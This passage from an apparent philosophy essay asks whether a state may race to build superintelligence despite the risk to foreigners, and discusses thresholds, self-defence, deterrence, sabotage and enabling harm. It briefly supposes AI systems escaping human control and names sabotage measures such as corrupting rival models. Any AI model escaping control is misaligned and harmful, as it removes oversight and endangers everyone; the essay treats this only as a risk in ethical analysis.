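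Cook's method works badly across borders, whatever its merits within one society. He would apply it separately to each culture, so Americans would decide how many American lives justify killing a Kenyan, and Kenyans would have no say. A fairer version would average the judgments of everyone at risk. Most of those people would be foreigners, who would probably demand a much stronger justification for harming them than a state in the AI race would.

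**Alexander's hostages.** Alexander thinks that thresholds also have absurd results in practice. Cook recounts an example of his in which it is permissible to torture one innocent person to save 100 lives, but not to save 99. A terrorist has hidden 100 hostages next to bombs, and the police torture his innocent mother to make him talk. Once he reveals where one hostage is, only 99 are still in danger, so it seems that the police have to stop, having tortured a woman to save one person. Cook replies that they may go on, because the torture is a single process that will save all 100.

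In another case there are only 99 hostages, so the police trick a disabled man into moving his wheelchair close to the bomb. That puts 100 people in danger, which is enough to permit the torture that saves everyone, including him. This case is more troubling for an AI race because a government that was not yet in enough danger to justify harming foreigners might put itself in enough danger by provoking its rival. A threshold deontologist could refuse to count dangers that a government creates on purpose. But a race may make a rival more frightened and aggressive without anybody planning it, in which case part of the danger that seems to justify racing comes from the race itself.

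In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore replies to Alexander that thresholds look like a desperate addition only if we misunderstand what happens below them. In his view, the most stringent obligation always takes priority. Below the threshold that is the duty not to harm, and above it the duty to prevent the disaster, so the same rule applies on both sides. This makes thresholds less mysterious, but if the two obligations are always competing, the theory starts to look like a way of counting consequences that gives extra weight to the harm an agent does himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a sliding threshold may give the same verdicts as a theory of that kind.

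**A threshold from self-interest.** Nissan-Rozen, Nisan and Nisan (2026) give the newest reply in *A contractualist approach to threshold deontology*. They want to explain why governments should usually keep their promises to oil companies but may raise taxes when prices soar. In their model, a government and a company deal with each other repeatedly. If the government keeps taxes low and the company explores for oil, each gets 3. If the government raises taxes while the company is exploring, the government gets 4 in that round. If trust breaks down, each gets only 1 a round from then on. The stakes vary at random, so in some rounds all these payoffs are many times larger than usual.

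The government gains an amount equal to the current stakes by breaking its promise, but loses twice the stakes in every later round. If it values each round at 90% of the one before, those later losses are worth 18 times the average stakes. It will therefore break its promise when the current stakes are more than 18 times the average, even if the company never trusts it again. If such extreme rounds can happen, a promise to keep taxes low whatever happens is not believable. But the two sides can settle on a rule that the government keeps its word except in extreme rounds. The company expects these exceptions and goes on exploring after them.

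In this model, the payoffs, the government's patience and how widely the stakes vary limit which thresholds are stable, but they do not determine a single number. In the worked example, any threshold from about 0.12 to 18 times the average stakes can be stable. At the bottom of that range, the government breaks its promise in almost nine rounds out of ten. Nissan-Rozen and colleagues recommend the highest stable threshold because it leaves both sides better off. That is a good reason, but it is based on both sides' welfare rather than on stability.

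They expect the approach to work for some other moral rules but not all. It might work for an AI treaty between two superpowers, since each could punish the other for cheating, and it suggests that they should list in the treaty the emergencies that would release them from it. It works much less well for bystander nations. The company can punish the government by not exploring, but Kenya has little to withhold from the United States or China, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to punish those responsible. If duties depended on the victim's power to retaliate, a state would owe the least to the people it could most easily hurt.

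### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer applies a threshold directly to nations. He normally forbids armies to attack civilians, but makes an exception for what he calls a "supreme emergency". According to *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, the exception applies only when the state is the victim of aggression, it is about to lose the war, and defeat would be catastrophic, with extreme and widespread violations of basic human rights. Waldron's *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* (2020) notes that people sometimes cite the British bombing of German cities in the early 1940s as an example.

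Proponents of racing often seem to describe a supreme emergency, especially when they fear that an authoritarian state will use AI to rule the world permanently. That could well be catastrophic in Walzer's sense. But a state that races because a rival might get ahead is not yet a victim of aggression or about to lose a war. Racing also endangers people in countries that have no part in the conflict, whereas Walzer's exception covers attacks on the enemy's civilians.

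A proponent might answer that Walzer's conditions suit an older kind of war. If a rival could gain a decisive lead in a few months, a state that waited until defeat was imminent would act too late. This answer has some force, but without the imminence condition, nearly any long rivalry could count as an emergency. Waldron asks whether a nation's enemies could also appeal to supreme emergency. If fear of losing a race is enough, Washington and Beijing can both do so, and each government's response gives the other more reason to be afraid.

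Some just war theorists reject Walzer's supreme emergency exception because they think no circumstances justify attacking civilians, as Primoratz explains in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*. Nathan Colaner points out an apparent paradox in holding both that armies may never target civilians and that they sometimes may. Johnson's view of constraints might resolve the paradox, because an army could be justified in attacking civilians while still doing something the civilians had a claim against.

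Others accuse Walzer of inconsistency, since he criticises both utilitarianism and terrorism by groups that are not states. Lund (2011) defends him in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, finding the supreme emergency doctrine morally troubling but tightly limited, and consistent with the value Walzer places on political communities. That value may give proponents of racing their best argument, because it suggests that losing a nation is worse than losing the same number of scattered individuals. But an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy every political community, including about 190 that are not in the race.

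Neu (2014), in *The supreme emergency of war*, criticises Walzer for requiring an emergency only when a state kills innocent people intentionally, and not when it merely foresees their deaths. He argues that if there are supreme emergencies at all, every war a state may justly fight must be one. A state in an AI race would not intend to kill foreigners, but if Neu is right, it cannot avoid Walzer's conditions by saying that the danger to them is a side effect.

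### Putting weights on lives

It is easier to see what these views imply if we put them into a formula. Let S be the number of citizens whom racing saves from the war, C the number of citizens it kills and F the number of foreigners it kills, all in expectation. Let w be the weight that the government gives to a citizen's life compared with a foreigner's, and k the extra weight that it gives to harming foreigners. Racing passes if

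w(S − C) ≥ kF.

In the original example, S is 7 million, C is 3.5 million and F is 78.5 million. If harming foreigners has no extra weight (k = 1), w must be at least 22.4, which is the number of foreigners who die for each citizen saved on balance. If harming them counts double (k = 2), w must be at least 44.9. If we treat Nagel's fifty as a ratio and set k at 50, a citizen must count for more than 1,100 foreigners.

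We can also choose w and ask how much added danger it would allow. Suppose that racing still saves 7 million citizens from war but adds *x* percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. Then C is 3.5*x* million and F is 78.5*x* million. With w at 10 and k at 1, racing breaks even when 10(7 − 3.5*x*) = 78.5*x*, so *x* is 70 ÷ 113.5, or about 0.62 points. Other weights give these limits:

| Weight on a citizen (w) | Most added risk allowed if k = 1 | Most added risk allowed if k = 2 |
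|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 points | 0.04 points |
| 5 | 0.36 points | 0.20 points |
| 10 | 0.62 points | 0.36 points |
| 22.4 | 1.00 points | 0.67 points |
| 100 | 1.63 points | 1.38 points |

If racing adds more than 2 percentage points of risk, it kills more citizens than it saves, so no amount of extra weight on citizens' lives would justify it. Below that limit, a government that gives its citizens ten times as much weight as foreigners can justify adding only about seven times as much risk as one that counts everyone equally.

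The formula favours racing by giving extra weight to killing foreigners but not to killing citizens, although the state would kill 3.5 million of its own people too. If killing them also counts double, the left side becomes w(S − 2C), which is zero in the example, so racing fails whatever w is. A government could answer that its citizens, unlike foreigners, can vote on the risk, which would be a reason to give extra weight only to killing foreigners.

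Even a large w is only a ratio, not a threshold beyond which racing kills too many foreigners to be permissible. If every number in the example is divided by 1,000, racing saves 3,500 citizens on balance and kills 78,500 foreigners. Someone who sets w at 25 approves of racing in both cases, since 25 × 3,500 is 87,500, which exceeds 78,500, and both sides of the formula are simply 1,000 times larger in the original. With a constant w, no number of foreign deaths is too many, provided that enough citizens benefit. Likewise, with a constant k, harming foreigners never becomes easier to justify, however many lives are at stake.

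To make this a threshold view, we have to let the weights change with the size of the stakes. For example, a government might give its citizens a weight of 25 until the foreign death toll reaches a million, and a weight of 1 after that. It could then race in the smaller case, where 78,500 foreigners die, but not in the original. A harm threshold would similarly apply to k, which might stay very high until the disaster is big enough and then fall to 1. In the original example, both weights fall to 1 and racing still fails. If only k falls, racing passes for anyone who gives citizens a weight of at least 22.4.

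The threshold of one million is arbitrary, as Ellis would expect. It would also be strange if one more foreign death could cut the weight given to every citizen to a twenty-fifth of what it was. A weight that shrinks gradually would avoid this sudden drop, but we would still need a reason for how fast it shrinks.

Ellis thinks the law can set reasonable cut-offs because it has aims. Legislators can use a law's aim to decide roughly where the line should go, then choose a precise point within that range. The same reasoning could help locate the partiality threshold if national partiality also has an aim. On Goodin's view, its aim is to see that everybody is looked after, so the threshold should lie roughly where other countries can no longer cope with a disaster themselves. That is still vague, but it is not arbitrary, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would be far beyond it.

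Miller has a harder time explaining why scale should matter. He values the relationship between compatriots for its own sake, and that relationship is no weaker when more foreigners are in danger. So if racing counts only as unequal aid, he needs some other reason to say that a government has favoured its citizens too much.

### A small chance of many deaths

Ellis's hostages will certainly die if you refuse to murder someone, whereas racing has only a one-in-five chance of making a difference to the war and a one-in-a-hundred chance of making a difference to humanity's survival. We therefore can't use a threshold for certain deaths to decide whether to race.

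Nagel, whom Cook quotes, would keep to absolute restrictions unless the reasons for breaking them were "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". If this applies to the harm threshold, a one in five chance of preventing a war is not enough to justify breaking a restriction. A proponent of racing could require the same certainty before national partiality gives way, and argue that a government need not stop favouring its citizens because of a 1% chance of disaster abroad.

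Small changes to Johnson's cases suggest that the two thresholds differ when success is unlikely. Suppose that Claudia's million dollars has only a 1% chance of working, but would save a million people if it did. The expected number of people saved is still 10,000, and keeping the money still seems selfish. Now suppose that Janik's device has only a 1% chance of stopping a bomb that will kill a million people. It is much harder to believe that he should cut open an innocent person to try it. He would be certain to kill someone for a remote chance of doing good, whereas Claudia would lose only money.

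A proponent could fairly object that racing exposes each foreigner to a 1% risk rather than cutting anyone open, so perhaps the state does not need to be as certain as Janik. If removing the device had only a 1% chance of killing the bystander, most of us would let Janik try it for a much smaller chance of success. But this reply weighs the low probability of harm against the probability of doing good, so it compares expected deaths, and racing fails on that comparison.

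Another way to apply a threshold to risks is to look at each possible future separately. Suppose that a citizen counts for 50 foreigners unless more than 10 million foreigners die, in which case everyone counts equally. In the future where war comes, no foreigners die, so the citizens keep their full weight. The expected weighted loss from holding back is then 20% × 35 million × 50, or 350 million lives. In the future where racing kills everyone, all lives count equally, so the expected loss from racing is 1% × 8.2 billion, or 82 million. This rule therefore permits racing by a wide margin.

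This method must be wrong, because it would let the state race even if racing were certain to kill 78.5 million foreigners. Those deaths would not occur in the futures where the state held back, so the method would still give its citizens their full weight there. A partiality threshold limits the harm a government may impose on outsiders to protect its citizens. To apply it, we have to compare the two policies instead of considering each future by itself. Racing kills 78.5 million foreigners in expectation, well over the threshold of 10 million, so the citizens lose their extra weight and the state may not race.

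A threshold of 10 million expected foreign deaths corresponds to an added risk of about 0.13 percentage points. No government could confidently say whether it was above or below that threshold, because no published estimate isolates the risk that one state adds by racing. This uncertainty matters more than halving or doubling the threshold would. A government that relied on being just below the threshold would be risking other people's lives on an estimate it had an incentive to keep low.

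## Racing as self-defence and the harm to bystander nations

A government might object that it should not have to count lives at all, because it is defending itself. If five men attack a woman and she can survive only by killing all five, most people think she may do so, even though more people die than if she had let them kill her. To defend racing in the same way, a government needs four premises:

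1. The rival poses an unjust threat to the state's citizens.
2. Racing is necessary, because nothing less harmful would meet the threat.
3. Racing would work, or at least has a reasonable chance of working.
4. The harm that racing does is proportionate to the harm it prevents.

Because all five men are attacking her, the woman does not have to weigh their lives against hers. If she could escape only by driving over five children, the number of lives would matter a great deal. So the defence also depends on who counts as an attacker.

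### Who can lose the right not to be harmed

Attackers are usually liable to be killed, meaning they have lost their right not to be killed. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) distinguishes this from deserving to die. If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody is in danger, but if he is only liable, there is not.

McMahan thinks people become liable, even if they are not at fault, when they act without objective justification and are responsible for a resulting threat of unjust harm. In one of his cases, a careful driver with a well-maintained car loses control in freak circumstances and is about to kill a pedestrian. The pedestrian may blow up the car to save herself, because the driver chose to do something he knew carried a small risk to others. Engineers who took every precaution with an AI system that then escaped control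 would be in much the same position.

A person can also help to cause a threat without being liable for it. A murderer's mother is not liable for her son's crimes. A man who presses "send" on his phone without knowing that a villain has wired it to a bomb is not liable either, because he could not have foreseen the danger. But an official whose bad legal arguments allow others to torture people is liable, even though he never touches a victim.

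The rival's leaders resemble the official, since they order the AI programme and could stop it. Most of the rival's population has far less to do with it, and bystander nations have no part in it. In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) counts anyone with no causal part in a danger as a bystander, and allows that someone with a minimal part may be one too. Suppose a Kenyan labels photographs for a living, and a Chinese company later uses them to train a targeting system. She is about as responsible as the man with the phone. A country that knowingly sold equipment for the rival's military programme would be a harder case, but few countries do this.

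Even if the rival's leaders are liable, their liability can justify harming only them and those who share their responsibility. A racing state needs a different justification for endangering bystanders, and it also has to show that it is responding to a threat.

### Whether the rival is attacking

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence because neither superpower has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese leaders do not, at least in public, talk or act as though they were trying to get there first. Rendall and colleagues also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks Americans constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls and let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government that thought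 it was under attack would hardly do.

There is evidence on the other side. A secret programme would not show up in public statements, and Rendall and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 news report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points to an announcement by Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, of a roadmap to superintelligence and investments of more than 53 billion dollars. A government may not share a company's ambitions, but it can adopt them quickly.

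Anthropic's fears about the Chinese Communist Party also do not depend on whether the Party is racing, because it could misuse powerful AI even if it developed the technology slowly. But a slower rival leaves more time to try alternatives to racing.

A government might be wrong about its rival and still have acted reasonably. McMahan imagines a villain who aims a gun at you and slowly squeezes the trigger. You both reasonably believe the gun is loaded, but it is not. If you kill him, you may have acted without justification, because he posed no danger, but you have a complete excuse. A state that races against a rival that is not racing is in a worse position, since most of the people it endangers have not tried to harm anyone. Its excuse is also weaker if evidence of the mistake was readily available.

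China could use the same argument against the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. That year, Amodei also wrote that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". Chinese officials could read both as evidence of an unjust threat.

### Whether racing is necessary and would work

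Self-defence does not permit unnecessary killing, even of a would-be murderer. In one of Thomson's cases, a man who hates you chases you across a meadow in a truck, and you have an anti-tank gun. You may blow up the truck if you have to, but if waving the gun and shouting would stop him, you must do that instead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not necessary, and revise the scores that make racing look like the best choice whatever the rival does. They lower the score for both sides racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely for everyone. They lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage is harder to win than proponents assume. The state's scores are then:

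| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 1 |

Racing no longer gains a state anything if its rival holds back, but it is still better than holding back if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever happens. They think no rival is certain to do so, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They also set aside the possibility that extinction is so much worse than losing that the outcome in which both race should score even lower.

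They doubt the value of winning because each new system may be only a little better than the last. A country might dominate rivals fifteen steps behind it but not a rival one step behind. The rival could stay close by stealing the leader's model weights, which leading companies can't yet protect from a determined state. It could also attack the leader's data centres. An intelligence explosion might open a large lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own systems.

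Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions of racing's proponents and argue that they count against racing. One of those assumptions is that superintelligence would be decisive, which gives the rival a reason to strike first. A state could therefore race without much risk of war only in three situations:

- Its rival has not realised what superintelligence would mean. But then there is no race to win.
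- It can keep the project secret. This is unlikely, because the project would need vast amounts of energy and computing power.
- Its rival expects to win. But then the race is close, and the leader has no spare time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman argue that each state most wants both to hold back. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone scores 2 and its rival scores 0. Each state should then race only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and the remedy is to let each side check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman think checking is feasible because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and have little connection with the rest of the economy. This seems optimistic, since the companies closest to building superintelligence earn their money by selling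 AI to ordinary businesses.

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe must be for a pause to serve a state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a winner who raced has a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. Their formulas then imply that a state should also pause if its rival pauses, provided that catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If its rival races, the state should pause only if catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad. If the loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

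A government that thought losing was as bad as extinction would see no added harm in catastrophe and would always race. One that thought extinction was more than nine times as bad as winning is good would pause even if its rival did not. The model gives no way to decide which view is right. The 15% is an assumption based on surveys of experts, and no journal had reviewed the paper when it appeared in May 2026. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model has only two players, so deaths in bystander countries such as Kenya don't count for either of them. A racing state that gave those lives any weight would consider catastrophe worse and have reason to pause sooner.

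Proponents of racing have two good replies. They say a treaty is worthless if the rival can cheat on it, and Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a healthy lead could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues answer that for this to work, China would have to stand by while America built superintelligence, then either accept American terms or let America overthrow its government with acceptable losses. Washington would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. The talks with China in autumn 2026 may be a small sign that it does, though nothing the two sides agreed there slows the race.

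Even if no treaty is possible, a government can try to reduce the danger in other ways before it races. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Rendall and colleagues likewise suggest sharing AI safety research, since no state gains if its rival loses control of its AI. A government that has not tried this is like the person in the meadow who fires without shouting first. The case for necessity would be much stronger if the rival were clearly racing and had refused a serious offer of inspections.

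### Killing a bystander to save yourself

Suppose, though, that China is racing and nothing else would stop it. The racing state still has to justify the danger to Kenya.

Thomson describes three ways of killing a bystander to save your own life, and thinks all of them are wrong. You may not turn a runaway trolley away from yourself and towards a man who can't get off the track. You may not shoot a heavy man so that he falls and stops the trolley. If a villain is shooting at you and you can escape only over a narrow footbridge, you may not rush across and knock off the man already on it.

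Racing is most like running across the bridge. Unlike the person who shoots the heavy man, a racing state doesn't need the bystanders for its plan to work. In another of Thomson's cases, you can destroy the trolley with your anti-tank gun, but the explosion will also kill someone standing beside the track. She thinks you may not fire.

These are all cases of trading one life for one other. Thomson leaves war aside as too hard. She thinks that if a pilot may bomb an arms factory next to a children's hospital, it must be partly because more is at stake in a war than in a private fight. So a proponent of racing can accept everything she says about trolleys and still argue that more is at stake in an AI race, because a state protects millions.

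That argument relies on a lesser-evil justification. McMahan allows that it may be right to kill an innocent person to avert a disaster, though this still wrongs the victim. Helen Frowe, another philosopher of war, also thinks we may, and sometimes must, harm people who are not liable if this prevents substantially greater harm. A state that relies on this justification can no longer avoid counting lives, and on the original figures racing is the greater evil.

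With different figures, a race could be the lesser evil, and a case from McMahan shows what would follow. A bomber pilot in a just war is about to destroy a military facility on the enemy's border, and the explosion will kill civilians just across the border in a neutral country. The civilians can't escape, but they have an anti-aircraft gun. McMahan stipulates that their deaths would be a proportionate side effect, so the pilot is justified in dropping the bomb. McMahan still thinks the civilians may shoot the pilot down, since they have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. But the pilot hasn't lost his right either, so he may defend himself against them, and outsiders must not take sides.

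If so, Kenyans would not have to put up with even a justified race. They could resist by any proportionate means, from trade boycotts to sabotage. But the racing state could then defend itself against Kenya, and Kenya's allies would have to stay out of it. This is hard to accept for an AI race, because it would let a powerful state use force against people who were only trying to stop it from endangering them. McMahan suggests a possible exception, in which the pilot's mission is so important that the civilians must sacrifice themselves for it. A proponent of racing would have to make a similar claim about Kenyans, and would need much better evidence for it than anyone has now.

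Jonathan Quong gives individuals more freedom, because he thinks each of us may value her own life above a stranger's. This can make it permissible to kill someone who threatens us through no fault of his own, such as a man who will crush us because a villain pushed him off a cliff. Quong thinks this permission can sometimes extend to harming other people who are not liable to be harmed, but that we may not use a bystander's body or property to save ourselves. Racing doesn't use bystanders, so this limit might not rule it out.

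It is doubtful that a state has such a licence. The licence seems to depend on how much each person's own life matters to her, but a state has no life of its own to favour, and its officials are deciding about other people's lives. A defender might compare the officials to bodyguards, who may do for a client what the client may do for herself. But although someone who pushes a stranger off the footbridge in terror has done wrong, we would judge a hired guard who calmly did it for her more harshly.

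Even if citizens could transfer their licences to the state, those licences would not permit this much harm. A woman who may save herself if one stranger dies as a result may not do so if 22 die, the ratio in the original example. Pooling 350 million such licences does not change the ratio. Each Kenyan also has a licence and could use it to resist.

### The precedent of nuclear deterrence

Governments have already endangered the whole world in the name of self-defence. The United States and the Soviet Union each deterred the other by threatening to kill tens of millions of people. A full-scale war between them would have spread radioactive fallout across neutral countries, and the smoke might have caused famines far from any target. Neither government asked people in other countries, such as Kenya and Brazil, whether they accepted this risk.

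The American theologian Paul Ramsey imagined a holiday weekend on which nobody dies on the roads, because every driver has discovered a baby tied to his front bumper. Ramsey thought this would be the wrong way to regulate traffic, even if it worked perfectly. Walzer replied that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading, because the babies are captives, whereas people threatened by nuclear weapons can go about their lives as usual.

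Ramsey compared nuclear deterrence to tying babies to car bumpers to make drivers careful. The babies resemble the people of Moscow or New York, whom deterrence threatens, more than they resemble bystander nations. A state racing to build AI does not endanger Kenyans in order to frighten China, so in that respect it does nothing as bad as tying babies to bumpers. But the babies do make drivers careful, whereas the danger an AI race poses to everyone slows the racers only if they believe in it, and fear of losing pushes them to go faster.

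The philosopher Douglas Lackey argued that deterrence wrongly imposes the risk of nuclear war on innocent people, and that it also does badly if we only count expected deaths. If one side gave up its nuclear weapons, the other might attack, but a one-sided attack would kill far fewer people than an all-out exchange. Gregory Kavka and others doubted that disarming would be as safe as Lackey thought. The same disagreement arises over AI. Holding back may leave a country more exposed to its rival, but it spares the rest of the world the danger from a second system.

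In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons at the request of the UN General Assembly. It found that threatening or using them would generally break the laws of war, but it could not say definitively whether doing so would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph that left this case open, and the president's vote decided it.

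A government could cite this to argue that the law gives more latitude to states whose survival is at stake. But the Court left that question open and declined to rule on the policy of deterrence. It also held that the law of neutrality applies whatever weapons a war involves, after quoting an argument that neutrality protects countries from damage that crosses their borders. And it found unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. As with Walzer's supreme emergency, merely being behind in AI would not be enough to qualify.

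Deterrence is a poor precedent for racing. It depends on each side being able to destroy the other, and Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence threatens to remove this mutual vulnerability. A state that wants a decisive advantage is trying to end the balance that is supposed to have kept the peace. Keeping roughly level with the rival and negotiating limits would be a closer parallel to deterrence. Unlike a nuclear missile, which does nothing until somebody launches it, an AI system might also escape control without anyone deciding that it should.

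### Whether racing protects bystanders from a worse winner

Proponents may answer that bystanders will also suffer if an authoritarian state wins, so racing defends them as well as citizens.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it instead, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese military dominance. A government that cares only about national survival counts both outcomes as equally bad, so it builds, because 10% is less than 20%.

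A Kenyan has no reason to count Chinese domination as equally bad as everyone dying. Suppose that an American or Chinese system would have a 10% chance of escaping control and killing everyone, and that China would not build one if the United States got there first. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds one, which means a 2% chance that everyone dies and an 18% chance of Chinese domination. If the United States builds one, there is a 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance of American domination. Even if American domination did her no harm, she would have to think Chinese domination more than about 44% as bad as everyone dying to prefer that the United States build. If American domination were 5% as bad as everyone dying, Chinese domination would have to be more than about 69% as bad.

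Proponents may say that China would be more careless, but in this example a Chinese system would need a 50% chance of escaping control before everyone was as likely to die if America held back as if it built. The argument for racing is much stronger if China is certain to build superintelligence unless America does first. The chance that everyone dies is then 10% either way, so all that matters to a Kenyan is which country would treat her better. The claim that racing protects bystanders therefore depends heavily on how likely the rival is to build, which the claim that racing is necessary also depends on.

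It also depends on what kind of country the winner would be. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have overwhelming power over everyone else in America too. That would make a coup much easier, and a race would make public oversight harder because racing requires speed and secrecy. Bystanders who trust America because it is a democracy therefore have to consider whether it would remain one after winning.

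Bystander nations can also say for themselves whether they want protection. Some, such as Taiwan, might well welcome it from America. But if a racing state prefers not to ask them, its claim to be racing for their sake is hard to believe.

Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb, considered a similar choice when scientists feared that a test might destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. Some people would disagree, but a government that acts on the opposite view imposes that risk on billions of people who might agree with Compton.

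### Sabotage as an alternative to racing

A state could also try to stop its rival's AI programme instead of outrunning it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will disable any rival project that threatens them. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes measures that escalate from cyberattacks to corrupting the rival's models, and then to destroying data centres or the supply of chips. The threat alone might make states hold back, provided each side can see what the other is building and is able to damage it.

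Sabotage has some moral advantages over racing. It targets the source of the threat, and it most directly affects the people running the programme, who may be liable. A cyberattack can ruin a training run without killing anyone. If sabotage works, it also makes bystanders safer by slowing AI development.

It has to pass the same tests as racing, however:

- **Threat.** The saboteur must have identified a dangerous project, and this is harder than it sounds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a state might wrongly believe its rival was training its most advanced system in a particular data centre and fire missiles at it.
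- **Necessity.** A state should threaten before it strikes, as you should shout at the man in the truck, and use a harsher measure only if a milder one would fail.
- **Effectiveness.** AI also improves through better algorithms and chips, which do not depend on large data centres, so sabotage can only delay it. It also deters only states that already believe advanced AI to be extremely dangerous or decisive. Still, a delay could give researchers time to work on safety.
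- **Proportionality.** A cyberattack may harm few people, but a missile strike on a nuclear power's data centre could start a nuclear war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so destroying the supply would kill or impoverish people who threaten nobody.

Even a cyberattack can reach bystanders. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, also infected computers in many other countries. It did little harm there, but a less precise weapon might have shut down hospitals.

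Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether a regime of sabotage or an open race would be more likely to lead to nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, but think one might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. So sabotage seems easier to defend than racing when it means limited cyberattacks on a clearly dangerous project, but not when it involves missiles.

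Whether sabotage protects bystanders also depends on the saboteur's own AI programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute two priorities to a state that races, slowing down its competitors and not slowing itself down. If the United States disabled a Chinese project while continuing its own, Kenyans would be safer from China's system but would still face the danger from America's. The United States could claim to be defending them only if it accepted the same limits on its own AI and let other countries check that it kept to them.

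## Responsibility for what others do with a racing state's AI

Even a government that limited its own AI and let other countries inspect it could endanger foreigners, because other people might get hold of what its companies had built. Criminals could use an American model to shut down a hospital in Nairobi, or a foreign government could use one to spy on its neighbours. The misusers would be to blame, but the racing state may share responsibility even though it did not want the harm and somebody else chose to cause it, because people can share responsibility for harm that they neither do themselves nor merely allow.

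### Enabling harm

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, explain what falls between doing harm and allowing it with four cases in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom, who is sitting at the bottom:

- Push: John pushes the cart.
- Stayback: The cart is already rolling. John could stop it by putting a rock in its way, but he doesn't.
- Remove: The cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and John takes the rock away.
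- Interpose: Tom could get out of the way, but John puts down a rock that blocks him.

They sort these cases by asking whether John contributed by acting, and whether an unbroken causal process runs from his action to the injury. John does harm in Push, where both are true, and allows it in Stayback, where neither is. In Remove and Interpose he acts but did not set the cart moving, so he enables the harm. Someone who hands over a weapon also enables harm, because the injury depends on what the other person does.

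Barry and colleagues tested the distinction on Americans whom they recruited online, 240 in each of three experiments. Half read versions in which John knew that Tom would be hurt and could easily have held back. The others read versions in which he did not know and nobody could expect him to. In the third experiment, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom. The average ratings were:

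| Case | John knew | John could not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Interpose | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Remove | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Stayback | 4.3 | 2.6 |

People thought that someone who knowingly enabled the injury owed about as much as someone who inflicted it, while someone who enabled it unknowingly owed no more than a bystander.

The study does not test the case that matters most for an AI race, in which a government foresees misuse but would lose its lead by preventing it. The John who knows about Tom can hold back without giving anything up. In another of the experiments, participants could answer only that John did harm or that he allowed it. When he knew about the danger and removed the rock anyway, 63% said he did harm, compared with 20% when he did not know. People seem to choose the label partly by how much they blame him, so calling a government an enabler may express a judgment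 about its guilt rather than support one.

Barry and colleagues also suggest that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it when we want to spare ourselves a burden, but easier to justify than doing harm when we want to spare somebody else one. A government that defends racing as national self-defence is saying that the nation is protecting itself, so it should accept the stricter standard rather than claim the more lenient one on the grounds that its officials are protecting other people, namely the citizens.

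### Whether a misuser's choice breaks the chain

According to an old idea in law and everyday morality, one person's responsibility ends where another's free choice begins. If a pharmacist sells sleeping pills to a man who poisons his brother with them, we blame the man, not the pharmacist. Lawyers call his choice a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that comes between the sale and the death. Assigning responsibility this way respects people's agency. It also limits responsibility, since otherwise the farmer who grew the poisoner's food would share the blame.

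Now suppose the man told the pharmacist what he wanted the pills for. His choice is just as free as before, yet she is clearly partly responsible for the death. So his freedom can't be what excused her in the original story. Her excuse was that she could not have foreseen what he would do.

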